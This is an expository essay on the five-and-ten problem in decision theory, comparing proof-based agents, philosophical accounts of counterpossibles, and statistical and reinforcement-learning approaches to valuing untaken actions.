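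This procedure also takes the $10 when it chooses between the bills. Suppose PA could prove that the procedure doesn't take some action. PA could then prove that this action leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false "if" clause. The procedure would return either this action or another that seemed to lead to the best outcome, but it can't return this one, because PA would then have proved something false. So either the procedure returns an action that really leads to the best outcome, or there is no action that PA can prove it won't take, and all the proofs it finds are genuine.

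The procedure is safe because it usually can't prove which actions it won't take. The "chicken rule", under which a program immediately takes any action it can prove it won't take, works similarly. Neither method gives the right value for an action already known to be impossible.

Soares and Fallenstein show what happens when the procedure has to evaluate an impossible action. Their example is a trivial program that always outputs "Low", where the possible outputs High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. If we ask the procedure which output would be best for this program, and it considers Med before High, it answers Med, because Peano arithmetic proves that the program never outputs Med, and therefore that if it did, it would get 3. Soares and Fallenstein raise the objection that such a program isn't making a decision. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, and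 they don't settle how complex an algorithm has to be to count as one.

The procedure also needs a halting oracle, which they excuse because they want to define the best choice, not to give a practical algorithm. It fails if the environment is random or if PA is too weak to prove the relevant statements. A version that handled chance would calculate expected utility conditional on the algorithm's output, which would mean conditioning on an event with probability zero for every output except the actual one.

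Garrabrant later conjectured, informally, that the length of proofs could help identify genuine counterfactual consequences. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a program that takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Action 2 pays 5. Almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so action 1 should be worth 10. But if the program takes action 1, PA must have proved that action 1 pays 10. PA can also verify that the program takes action 1, so it can prove that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so PA is inconsistent and action 1 pays 0.

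This is the cosmic-ray mistake in a purely logical form. The action is taken as evidence about the conditions that would lead the program to choose it, so it is evaluated in a world where arithmetic does not hold.

### Whether all such statements are trivially true

Philosophers have a standard reason to doubt that counterpossibles can guide action. On the usual account, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in all the possible worlds where A holds that are most similar to our own. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the statement is true whatever B is. Kocurek recounts in *Counterpossibles* that David Lewis suggested one might shrug at such a supposition and say that "anything you like would be true". On this view, known as vacuism, "if the program took the $10, it would get $10" and "if the program took the $10, it would get $0" are both true, so an agent can't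 use such statements to rank its actions.

The program's computer could malfunction and output "10", but this possibility doesn't solve the problem. Kocurek illustrates why with an example of Vander Laan's, in which a student writes a program that looks for a contradiction in PA and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The statement "If the program printed 'Contradiction!', PA would be consistent" seems false, even though a fault could make the computer print the word. When we judge the statement, we apparently assume that the program is working properly, even if this makes the supposition impossible.

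Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, defend the main alternative, on which some counterpossibles are false. They use Daniel Nolan's example of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. If Hobbes had secretly succeeded, the sick children in the mountains of South America at the time surely wouldn't have cared, since they wouldn't have known. But on the usual account, it is true both that they would have cared and that they wouldn't.

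Their solution is to add impossible worlds. Logic works as usual at possible worlds. At an impossible world, we assign each sentence a truth value directly, so a sentence can be true without its logical consequences being true. "If A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in every relevant world where A holds, including impossible ones. For the program, we could choose a world where it outputs "10", its world's code is unchanged, and it gets $10. "It would get $0" is false there, as we wanted.

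However, there is also an impossible world where the program outputs "10" and gets $0. The formal framework allows both worlds and doesn't determine which one is relevant. Berto and colleagues discuss a rule that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible world, but this rule can't tell us which of two impossible worlds is closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) says that one difficult question for this approach is what makes one impossible world closer than another. It also notes that even philosophers who accept that some counterpossibles are false disagree about those with logically impossible "if" clauses. Demski and Garrabrant think their proof-based agents need to reason about counterpossibles of this kind.

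Timothy Williamson, the leading defender of vacuism, argues that our intuitions about counterpossibles break down when we think them through. Suppose someone answers "11" to the question "What is 5 + 7?". It seems false that if 5 + 7 were 13, this answer would have been right. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps, 0 would be 1. Someone who gave 0 right answers would then also have given 1. The same reasoning applies to the bills. If the program, whose output is 5, had the output 10, then 5 would equal 10, and the two bills would be worth the same.

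Defenders of impossible worlds reply that we suspend some of ordinary arithmetic when we make the supposition, so we can't always go on reasoning this way. We can't suspend all of it, because mathematicians often prove that something is impossible by supposing it and deriving a contradiction with ordinary mathematics. Berto and colleagues answer that the context of a proof keeps the mathematical facts fixed. Kocurek finds both sides' accounts of such proofs reasonable but incomplete. An agent choosing between the bills needs something more definite, because it has to suspend enough arithmetic to suppose that its output is 10 and keep enough to work out what it would be paid. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic such a supposition would break, and aren't sure the question is meaningful.

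Counterpossibles about algorithms seem to have definite answers in at least one area. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, discusses the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is valid, which no algorithm can solve in general. It is true that if an algorithm could solve it, an algorithm could also solve the halting problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. But it is false that an algorithm could then also decide every question of arithmetic. Mathematicians can tell the true claim from the false one because they have an exact definition of solving one problem given the answers to another. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein knew of no comparable method for working out what would follow if a program gave an output that it doesn't give.

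## The view that learned extrapolation dissolves the five-and-ten problem

One answer to the five-and-ten problem is that an agent needs only a learned function that estimates the reward for taking an action in a given situation, and can then choose the action with the highest estimate. A shop's recommendation software chooses products this way, and it can consider showing a different product without supposing that arithmetic is different. On this view, the five-and-ten program went wrong because it searched for the value of the $10 among proofs about its own output, when it could have learned from experience what bills are worth.

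### A number for every bill

Let q(x, a) be the estimated reward of action a in situation x. Suppose the records contain three decisions, in which people took a $1, a $2 and a $5 bill and got $1, $2 and $5. Nobody has taken a $10. The analyst assumes that the reward is some fixed multiple b of the bill's face value, and fits b by least squares, the usual method, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

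b = Σ aᵢrᵢ / Σ aᵢ² = (1×1 + 2×2 + 5×5) / (1² + 2² + 5²) = 30/30 = 1

So q(x, 10) = 10, which is correct. The calculation still involves a division, but the denominator comes from the bills people did take and doesn't include the probability of taking the $10.

A program can use this function to choose:

```
A():  for each bill a on the table, compute q(a)
      return the bill with the highest q(a)
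```

It computes 5 and 10, and returns 10. The argument from Löb's theorem no longer works, because its first step was that the program would find a proof of the spurious sentence and return 5. This program doesn't search for proofs, so it returns 10 whether or not the sentence is provable. The sentence is that taking the $10 pays $0, which is now false.

Peano arithmetic can prove that the program returns 10, since this takes only a few multiplications. Taking the $5 is therefore now the impossible action, so arithmetic also proves "if the program takes the $5, it gets $0" and the same statement with any other payoff. These proofs are harmless because q(5) is still 5. The program could even contain all of them, along with a proof of its own choice, and still assign the $5 a sensible value.

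The fitted line also copes better with the cosmic rays. Suppose the records hold a thousand decisions for each of the three smaller bills, and one in which a damaged program took a $10 and had $2 left after repairs. Averaging the $10 entries gives $2. Fitting the line to all the entries gives

b = (30,000 + 20) / (30,000 + 100) ≈ 0.997

and so a value of about $9.97 for the $10. Three thousand ordinary entries outweigh the odd one. They would also outweigh it if $10 bills really were worth only $2, but that would be an ordinary statistical mistake, which more $10 entries would correct.

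### When a cutoff decides who gets treated

Statisticians have estimated the effects of actions that a deterministic rule excludes since at least 1960. In a regression discontinuity design, every unit has a score and gets the treatment exactly when that score reaches a cutoff c, so anyone who knows the rule and the score can deduce whether the unit got the treatment. At every score, one of the two actions has probability zero, so positivity fails everywhere. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) describes this as an extreme lack of common support and says the analysis fundamentally relies on extrapolation.

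The extrapolation covers only a very short distance. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be a unit's potential outcomes with and without treatment, and X its score. Units exactly at the cutoff all get the treatment, so their average Y(0) is the value of an action that never occurs there. Units just below the cutoff do not get it, and their average outcome is in the data. If the average of Y(0) changes smoothly with the score, without a jump at c, the units just below show what it would be at c. The effect of treatment at the cutoff is then

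E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c] = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The first limit approaches the cutoff from above and the second from below. Everything on the right-hand side is observable. The economists Hahn, Todd and van der Klaauw formalised this argument in 2001.

The book's running example, from a study by Meyersson, uses the 1994 mayoral elections in Turkey. The score is an Islamic party's margin of victory over its strongest secular rival, and the "treatment" is an Islamic mayor. About 12 percent of the 2,629 municipalities elected one. In those municipalities, a smaller share of young women had finished high school by 2000. This could mean that Islamic mayors held back women's education, or that the places that elected them were more religiously conservative to begin with. Among the closest elections, a larger share of young women finished high school where the Islamic party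 had barely won than where it had barely lost.

This is good evidence against the idea that a rule which excludes an action leaves nothing to estimate. Under election law, a municipality where the Islamic party came first could not have had a secular mayor, yet we can sensibly ask what a secular mayor would have done there, because a few people could have voted differently. But the program's code and input are both fixed, so nothing corresponds to those few votes unless we change one or the other.

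The method also gives an answer only at the cutoff. The Islamic party lost by 28 percentage points on average, and the close races provide little evidence about what its mayors would do in a strongly secular town. *Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Design Using Comonotonicity* (2025) restates the result for rules that depend on several scores, where the cutoff becomes a frontier between two regions, and proposes a further assumption for extrapolating beyond it. Some such assumption is necessary because the design alone provides little information about units away from the cutoff, whose outcomes under the other treatment are never observed (*Extrapolating Away from the Cutoff in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, 2023). The $10 bill is in the same position as those units, since the nearest bill in the records is $5 away.

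A more cautious analyst can give a range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) does this by limiting how sharply outcomes may change between similar cases. For the bills, suppose only that the payout changes by at most $1 per dollar of face value, the tightest limit the three records allow. The $5 bill pays $5, so the $10 bill could pay anything from $0 to $10. That range includes the correct answer, $10, but also amounts below $5, which would make the $5 bill the better choice.

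*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses such ranges to choose a new policy, optimising for the worst case they allow. It applies this method to the risk scores that American courts use before trial, where the existing rule is deterministic. For rules with several cutoffs, *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) proves that the new policy does no worse than the existing one, apart from an error that vanishes as the data grow. Suppose the existing policy is "always take the $5". The $10 might pay $0, so a learner that must do no worse than this policy will keep taking the $5. If it also assumes that a bigger bill never pays less than a smaller one, the worst case for the $10 rises to $5, which only ties with taking the $5.

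Many statisticians also decline to fill some empty cells. Some patients in a trial die before anyone can measure their quality of life. A model fitted to the survivors could predict a number for the dead, but *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats the outcome as well-defined only for patients who survive, so it restricts the comparison to those who would survive under either treatment. Wages for people without jobs raise the same issue. The economist James Heckman treated these wages as missing values to be modelled, while others have argued for comparing only people who would have a job either way. A fitted function will return a number in all these cases, so getting one for the $10 doesn't settle whether the value was missing or undefined.

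### What Demski concedes

Demski has come some way towards the learning view. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes that the values an agent uses to decide are counterfactual if they are still well-defined for actions it knows it won't take. By this test, the fitted line supplies counterfactuals, since it gives the $5 a value of $5 even for a program that provably takes the $10.

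The post also considers a permissive theory, in which there is no objectively correct way to work out what an untaken action would bring. It compares this to probability theory, which made progress by leaving people's starting beliefs open and requiring only that they be coherent. For counterfactuals, the basic requirement would be that the prediction for the action the agent does take matches what happens. A line fitted to past payouts aims to meet this requirement and is otherwise unconstrained. Demski thinks the permissive theory is too weak, because an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its ordinary conditional ones will accept bets that lose money overall. But Demski also wants to avoid calculating the counterfactual expectations from the conditional ones, because doing so introduces the trouble with proofs. The post doesn't construct a method that avoids both problems.

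In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy defended a learning approach called infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent's hypotheses may describe only part of how the world behaves. If one of these partial hypotheses is correct, the agent should eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis implies it can. Demski objected that such agents don't "respect logic", meaning that they need not give probability 1 to what they can prove. Kosoy asked for a specific toy scenario in which this would make an infra-Bayesian agent fail. Demski had none, and found it plausible that these and other reinforcement learning algorithms handle even Troll Bridge, a harder relative of the five-and-ten problem, "just fine without giving us insight into the correct reasoning". The algorithms would eventually discard any hypothesis that led them to do badly.

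For anyone who wants an agent that takes the $10, this concedes almost everything. Demski, however, wants to know how an agent should reason. A very capable learning agent presumably does something like logic internally, even if its training algorithm doesn't mention logic, so one can still ask how that internal reasoning avoids the spurious proof. I find it hard to call a problem dissolved when—

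as here—the difficulty may only have moved from the training algorithm into whatever the algorithm learns.

The concession is also a judgement of plausibility, unsupported by a theorem or experiment. One of Kosoy's own conditions for learning is that there are no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't recover from. In the simplest case, time is divided into episodes that don't affect each other, and the agent has finitely many hypotheses. A standard bandit algorithm then treats each hypothesis as an arm and learns which ones are worth acting on. Kosoy adds that practical algorithms with guarantees of this kind exist only for very limited sets of hypotheses, such as environments with few states.

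### Traders that take the action as an input

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen tries to combine learning with reasoning about logic. A Garrabrant inductor, or logical inductor, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. It runs a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on the statements. Traders that predict well grow richer and gain more influence over the prices, which serve as the probabilities.

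Using such a market's probability of a payoff conditional on taking the $10 would bring back the ratio formula. Benson-Tilsen instead gives each trader a candidate action as an input. The traders bet once supposing that the agent takes the $5 and once supposing that it takes the $10. This yields a separate set of probabilities for each action, from which the agent calculates expected utilities. After the agent acts, the scheme scores the traders only on their bets for the action taken.

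A simplified market shows the weakness of this scoring. Suppose two traders make predictions, and the price is the average of those predictions, weighted by the traders' wealth. Both predict $5 for the $5 bill. For the $10 bill, one predicts $10 and the other $0. If the accurate trader starts with 40 percent of the wealth, the price of the $10 bill is $4, and the agent takes the $5 bill. Both traders were right about the $5 bill, so their shares of the wealth don't change, and the next round is the same. If the accurate trader starts with 60 percent, the price of the $10 bill is $6, the agent takes it, and the other trader loses money.

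Benson-Tilsen offers the scheme as a natural baseline and says that it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals". The scheme removes the division by zero, even for an agent that reasons about logic, but the bad prediction remains for the same reason as in the bandit problem.

### Large estimates for untried actions

Software that learns from logs has put extrapolation to a practical test. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. It usually learns a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. For each recorded step, with reward r and next state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate towards the target

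y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over every action a′ available in the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this is dangerous with a fixed log. The maximum may fall on an action that nobody took in s′, and if the estimate for that action is too high, the error spreads to the estimates for earlier steps.

Suppose an agent can either accept $6 and go home or walk to a table that holds a $5 bill and a worthless $100 bill of stage money. Everyone in the log who walked to the table took the $5. A learner that has fitted the line through the origin values the stage money at $100. With γ = 0.9, its target for walking to the table is 0.9 × 100 = 90, but the correct value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The learner turns down the $6, walks to the table, takes the stage money and gets nothing. More records of people walking to the table wouldn't help, because each one would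 produce the same target of 90.

This can happen even when the estimates are right on average, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select an action that the learner has overrated. Suppose three untried actions are each worth $5, and the learner's estimate for each is independently $3 or $7 with equal probability. The chance that at least one estimate is $7 is 7/8, so the highest estimate averages 7/8 × $7 + 1/8 × $3 = $6.50.

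Fujimoto and colleagues studied this problem in 2019, and it became a central concern of the field. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simple case in which the learner keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair. For a pair that isn't in the data, the update is undefined, so the entry keeps its random initial value. If that value is high, the maximum selects it. The learner has a value for every action and never divides by zero, but its values for pairs missing from the data are arbitrary.

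### Marking untried actions down

The usual remedy is pessimism. The learner subtracts a penalty Γ that is large where the data are thin:

Q̃(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

After lowering its uncertain estimates, the agent takes the action with the highest reduced value. An agent that can experiment often raises uncertain estimates instead, so that it will try those actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raising them is counterproductive with a fixed log. Other methods act earlier. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the learner use actions with less uncertain values when it calculates its targets, so that fewer errors enter the estimates.

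In the bills example, suppose the penalty is κ dollars for each dollar between a bill's face value and the nearest face value in the records. At κ = 1.2, the stage money scores 100 − 1.2 × 95 = −14, so the learner rejects it and sensibly accepts the $6 at the start. But a genuine $10 bill scores 10 − 1.2 × 5 = 4, so the learner takes the $5 instead. No κ gets both choices right, because the learner rejects the stage money only if κ is above 1 and takes the $10 only if κ is below 1.

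A pessimistic learner can therefore take the $5 without having proved anything about itself. This is by design, since *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* accepts that such a policy avoids poorly covered actions even when their true value might be high. The economics survey explains that the method's guarantee depends on how well the data cover the states and actions of the best policy, which is a great advantage over methods that need data on everything. But the guarantee doesn't help here, because the best policy is to take the $10 and the all-$5 log has no data on that action.

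### Learning how the world works first

Extrapolation can also work very well. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh et al., 2022) compares agents that learn values directly with agents that first learn a model of what each action does. One example is an animal that has seen a fallen tree serve as a bridge to food, and has separately knocked over a decaying tree for no reward. The animal then meets a decaying tree beside a stream, with food on the far side. It has never pushed a tree in that situation, but if it has learned what pushing does to trees, it can work out that pushing this one would be worthwhile.

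The experiment used three-by-three mazes with the goal in the top left corner. Every agent had complete data on mazes with one wall. The test mazes had two walls, and for these some agents had data only on the moves along the correct path. In one cell of one test maze, for example, the only recorded move was to the right, which was correct there but a mistake from the same cell in every one-wall maze. The agents that learned values directly generalized from the one-wall mazes and preferred unrecorded moves in that cell. The agents with a model chose correctly, and the model's predictions of where each move would lead were nearly perfect, even for the unrecorded moves.

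The model succeeded because the mazes have a simple structure, in which the result of a move depends only on the agent's position and whether a wall is in the way. Young and colleagues also prove that learning a model first can rule out more value functions than learning values directly, but not if the model could be any mapping from states and actions to results. The two-bill world has an even simpler structure, so a learner should have no trouble with it. But the learner would then value the $10 correctly because it assumes that untried bills work like tried ones, and that assumption can't come from the data on the $5 alone.

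### Values that training distorts

A learned function may also rank untaken actions badly when the agent has plenty of data on them. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in three Atari games, using agents with either ordinary or robust training. Robust training is meant to stop tiny changes to the screen image from changing the agent's choice. It adds a penalty when a slightly altered image could bring another action close to, or above, the preferred one.

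Korkmaz tested the agents' values for actions they don't normally take by overriding their choices in a random share of the game's states. In one version, the agent had to take the action it ranked second, and in the other, the action it ranked last. If the ranking is right, forcing the second-ranked action should lower the score less than forcing the last-ranked one. The table gives the average loss over all shares of overridden states, where 0 is no loss and 1 is the loss of the whole achievable score.

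| Game | Training | Loss from second-ranked action | Loss from last-ranked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Ordinary | 0.191 | 0.398 |
| BankHeist | Robust | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | Ordinary | 0.247 | 0.393 |
| RoadRunner | Robust | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | Ordinary | 0.302 | 0.311 |
| Freeway | Robust | 0.351 | 0.241 |

In all three games, the robustly trained agents lost more from their second choice than from their last. The ordinary agents lost more from their last choice, as they should, but in Freeway the difference of 0.009 is smaller than the margin of error. The robustly trained agents also gave their preferred actions higher values than the ordinary agents did, although the two kinds of agent scored about equally well.

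Korkmaz explains the reversal with a small environment that has two states and three actions. Action 1 is best in the first state, action 2 is best in the second, and action 3 is second-best in both. Suppose the correct values in the first state are 1 for action 1, 0.09 for action 2 and 0.10 for action 3. The penalty falls if training raises the parameters of actions 1 and 2 and lowers those of action 3, the second-best action in both states. A change of 10 percent each way gives 1.1, 0.099 and 0.09. Action 1 still ranks first, though its value is now too high, but actions 2 and 3 have changed places. Korkmaz proves that distorted values like these can do better on the full training objective than the correct ones.

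Korkmaz concludes that robust training gives untaken actions random values, which overstates the results, because random values wouldn't produce the same reversal in all three games. The test is also indirect, because Q(s, a) is the value of departing from the best action once, whereas these agents had to depart from it repeatedly. Still, the reversal is large in BankHeist. It matters for the learning view because an agent can choose well as long as it ranks the right action first, whatever values it gives the others, so its score in normal play wouldn't reveal the reversal.

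The training data supported these actions even though the agent did not take them, since agents of this kind try many actions while they train. Korkmaz could also check the actions' values by overriding the agent's choices from outside the game. Someone could likewise override the program with the two bills by replacing its output with "10", and the payoff would be $10, as the fitted line predicts.

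## The view that extrapolation hides the counterfactual in the model's assumptions

The line through the payoffs of the $1, $2 and $5 bills predicts $10 for the $10 bill. Other curves fit the same three payoffs exactly and predict something else. One of them is

r(v) = v − (v − 1)(v − 2)(v − 5) / 36

where v is the bill's face value. When v is 1, 2 or 5, one of the brackets is zero, so the curve gives $1, $2 and $5. When v is 10, the brackets are 9, 8 and 5. Their product is 360, so the prediction is 10 − 10 = $0, the same figure as in the spurious proof. An agent that uses this curve takes the $5.

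Dividing by 72 instead of 36 gives a prediction of $5, and dividing by −360 gives $11. For any amount other than $10, some divisor gives a curve that predicts it, and every such curve passes through all three records. The preference for the line must therefore come from somewhere other than the records, and without it the agent has no reason to take the $10.

There are good reasons to prefer the line. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height at zero, so two records are enough to fix it. The third record could have fallen off the line, but it didn't. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so it can be made to fit any three records. But this argument depends on which kinds of rule we expect in the world, and the log doesn't contain that information. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* calls the assumption that a model extrapolates accurately to unsupported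 actions "strong and unverifiable". It instead assumes a limit on how sharply outcomes change. A limit of $1 per dollar rules out the cubic, which falls by more than $3 per dollar near the $10 bill, but still allows a payoff of $0 for that bill.

So far this is an ordinary prediction problem, and someone could settle it by taking a $10 bill. Scott Garrabrant has argued that a similar assumption causes more serious problems when the agent is part of the world it is predicting.

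### A proposal with infinitesimal probabilities

The argument arose in the comments on the 2018 post by abramdemski and Garrabrant, where Gurkenglas doubted that the five-and-ten problem would survive even a tiny amount of uncertainty. Gurkenglas proposed an agent that chooses a probability p of taking the $10, instead of choosing a bill. Neither bill may have probability zero. The agent assumes that its utility is a linear function of p, searches for a proof of which linear function it is, and then chooses the best p.

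If the $10 is better, the best p would be 1, which the rules forbid. Gurkenglas therefore allowed infinitesimal probabilities. An infinitesimal ε is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, so the agent can choose p = 1 − ε.

Now suppose that the agent finds a proof of the spurious function, on which the $5 is worth $5 and the $10 is worth $0. It makes p as small as it can, which is ε. The spurious function predicts

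5(1 − ε) + 0 × ε = 5 − 5ε

but the world pays

5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε

If ε = 0.01, the prediction is $4.95 and the true expected payoff is $5.05. In the original problem, the spurious sentence was true because the program didn't take the $10. This agent takes it with some probability, so acting on the spurious function makes the function false, and the argument from Löb's theorem no longer works.

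Garrabrant replied that this was a small amount of exploration, not just uncertainty. An agent that never took the other action would have no justification for being unsure which one it would take. Real exploration is also risky, because an agent that can't be reset will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. Gurkenglas answered that events of probability ε never happen and only keep the agent's reasoning from dividing by zero.

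On that reading, Garrabrant said, the agent has something like an endless private sequence of random bits, and it explores only if every bit is 0. Whoever gives it these bits promises that they don't affect the rest of the world. The agent can then compare "explore and take the $5" with "explore and take the $10", and nothing else will differ. This is a causal counterfactual, but the designer has constructed it. The promise fails if something in the world learns from the exploring cases, because it could punish the agent in one case for what the agent did in another.

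### Matching pennies

Garrabrant also objected to the straight line. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Here the agent wins $1 if the choices match and nothing otherwise. Its opponent is Omega, the usual name for a powerful predictor in these puzzles. Omega can predict the agent's probability p of choosing heads, but not which side the agent will choose, so it chooses heads if p is below ½ and tails otherwise. The agent's expected winnings are p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, so the graph rises from $0 at p = 0 to 50 cents at p = ½, then falls back to $0 at p = 1.

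An agent that assumes linearity can go wrong here. If it knows only that "always heads" and "always tails" win nothing, it predicts $0 for every p and misses the 50 cents at p = 0.5. If it knows only that p = 0.1 wins 10 cents and p = 0.2 wins 20 cents, it predicts a full dollar for "always heads", which wins nothing.

Gurkenglas had a good answer to this. The agent has a source of randomness that Omega can't predict, so it should treat "choose heads with probability p" as a separate action for each p. Utility is then linear in the infinitesimal mixture of these actions, and the agent correctly settles on p = ½. Garrabrant agreed that this was the way to think about the game, but the proposal assumed linearity, which it "didn't empirically observe", and an agent has to know when it can make that assumption.

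Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide between "always heads" and "always tails". If Omega can't predict the toss, this is the same as p = ½ and wins 50 cents on average. If Omega can predict the toss, the agent wins nothing. The two pure actions are worth $0 in both cases, so extrapolating from their values to the value of the mixture requires an assumption about which parts of the agent Omega can predict.

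*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) states such an assumption explicitly. The paper discusses Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second, smaller prize. If the predictor simulates the agent, a simulated agent may randomise too. The paper assumes that the agent's beliefs about what the simulated agents do depend on its known probability of taking one box, not on the result of its own randomising. Under this assumption, evidential and causal decision theory agree on the expected payoff of each result, although Newcomb's problem is a standard example of how they differ.

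### A line through one point

Garrabrant then asked what it would mean to prove that utility is a particular linear function. Suppose the agent proves that p is ½ and that its expected payoff from the two bills is $7.50. The correct function for plain bills, 5 + 5p, gives this result. So do the constant 7.5, on which the choice makes no difference, and 10 − 5p, which swaps the values of the two bills.

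Preferring simple curves helped rule out the cubic, but it doesn't help here because all three functions are straight lines. It takes two points to determine a line, and an agent with a single provable output supplies only one. Garrabrant concluded that the utility function isn't defined until someone has divided up the world so that other values of p can replace the real one.

Gurkenglas replied that the agent never proves its choice with certainty. Before acting, it checks a "ceremonial" bit that always tells it to ignore the exploration, but it reasons as if the bit had probability ε of flipping. If the agent later examined its own design, it might notice that checking the bit does nothing, but it would also notice that its counterfactual reasoning would crash without the bit, so it would leave the bit alone.

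Garrabrant's last example avoids this. The agent has a twin with the same source code, and each has its own pair of bills. If they take different bills, a consistency checker leaves both with nothing.

The agent can prove that it and its twin do the same thing, so its expected payoff is 5 + 5p. Suppose it can also prove that its twin takes the $5. Then taking the $10 would cause a mismatch, so the expected payoff is 5 − 5p. The agent now has proofs of two different payoff functions. Gurkenglas hadn't specified what the agent should do in this case, so Garrabrant assumed that it takes the $5 by default. The twin has the same code, so it takes the $5 too. Therefore, if there is a proof that both take the $5, then they do, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

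The agent ignores proofs about its own action because there is always a chance that it will explore. But the harmful proof is about the twin, which counts as part of the environment, so the agent doesn't ignore it. Garrabrant objected that the proposal relied on a "snuck in" separation between agent and environment, and that this separation could be drawn incorrectly.

Garrabrant considered two repairs. The agent could respond to conflicting proofs by taking an action they disagree about, but this is close to the chicken rule, which would make the rest of the proposal unnecessary. Or its proof system could be unable to prove what the agent does. This is hard to arrange, because a system that fails to prove "I take the $5" might still prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which is enough to complete the argument.

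Gurkenglas had an answer to the twin as well. The twin has a bit of its own, which might turn out differently, so the agent can't prove that they will act alike. It can only prove that they do so with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε². If both aim for the $10, each can expect

(1 − ε)² × 10 + ε² × 5

With ε = 0.01, this is about $9.80, compared with about $4.90 if both aim for the $5, so the agent takes the $10. The exchange ends there.

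This calculation gives the right answer because the twin's aim changes along with the agent's, while the twin's bit stays independent. Other ways of dividing up the twin give other answers. Taking the $10 would have looked nearly worthless if the calculation had kept the twin's aim fixed at the $5, and the two machines could never have differed if they had taken their random bits from the same source. Gurkenglas chose a sensible division, but an agent that knows only the two programs still needs a way to find it.

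### Several counterfactuals from the same records

Even unlimited data on every action can leave a counterfactual open. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two envelopes, and each envelope pays $5 half the time and $10 half the time. Someone might be filling them in either of two ways:

- They toss a coin and put the same bill in both envelopes, $5 for heads and $10 for tails.
- They toss a coin to decide which envelope gets the $10, and put the $5 in the other.

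The records look the same under both methods, with each combination of envelope and payoff making up a quarter of the entries. An experimenter who forces the agent to choose a particular envelope also gets the same results under both. But if the agent opens the left envelope and finds $5, the right one would have paid $10 under the second method and not under the first.

The second method is an "exclusive or" (XOR) of the toss and the agent's choice, so its result depends on whether the two are the same or different. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) has an abstract version of this example. In two models, a variable Z behaves like a fair coin toss whatever the value of another variable X. In the XOR model, but not the other, Z would have been different if X had been different. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that experiments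 don't settle such questions because the questions combine what happened in one world with what would have happened in another, and neither observations nor experiments on their own describe two worlds at once.

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) describes a family of XOR models in which knowing the result of every experiment that sets variables by hand still leaves some yes-or-no questions unanswered. The number of these questions grows in proportion to the number of variables. Every combination of observed values has a positive probability in these models, so a lack of overlap isn't the reason the questions remain unanswered.

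An agent choosing between the envelopes doesn't need the missing answer, since both are worth $7.50 on average. The example is therefore only limited evidence against extrapolation, which aims only to get such averages right. The program with the two bills, however, has to work out what would happen in one fully specified case, with nothing to average over. It has to rely on a mechanism, and someone has to decide which parts of that mechanism stay the same when its output changes.

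### When the model includes the computed choice

A small illustration, not taken from the literature, shows how this decision can disappear into an ordinary regression. Let c be the bill that the program's code computes, and let a be the bill that leaves the table. The records contain fifty decisions in which an earlier version of the program computed $5, took the $5 and got $5, and fifty in which it computed $10, took the $10 and got $10. An analyst who has both columns fits

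r = b × a + d × c

In every entry a equals c, so the model fits perfectly whenever b + d = 1. The analyst wants to know what happens if the $10 leaves the table when the code has computed $5. The model's prediction is 10b + 5d, and the records allow all of these:

| Weight on the bill taken (b) | Weight on the bill computed (d) | Predicted payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10 |
| 0 | 1 | $5 |
| −1 | 2 | $0 |

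Overlap fails by construction. Nobody took the $10 in any entry where the code computed $5, and more entries of the same kind won't change this.

The analyst can restore overlap by deleting the column for c. All hundred decisions then count as the same situation, each bill was taken in half of them, and the model predicts $10 for the $10 bill. The deletion is harmless if the payoff depends only on the bill taken, as it does with plain bills.

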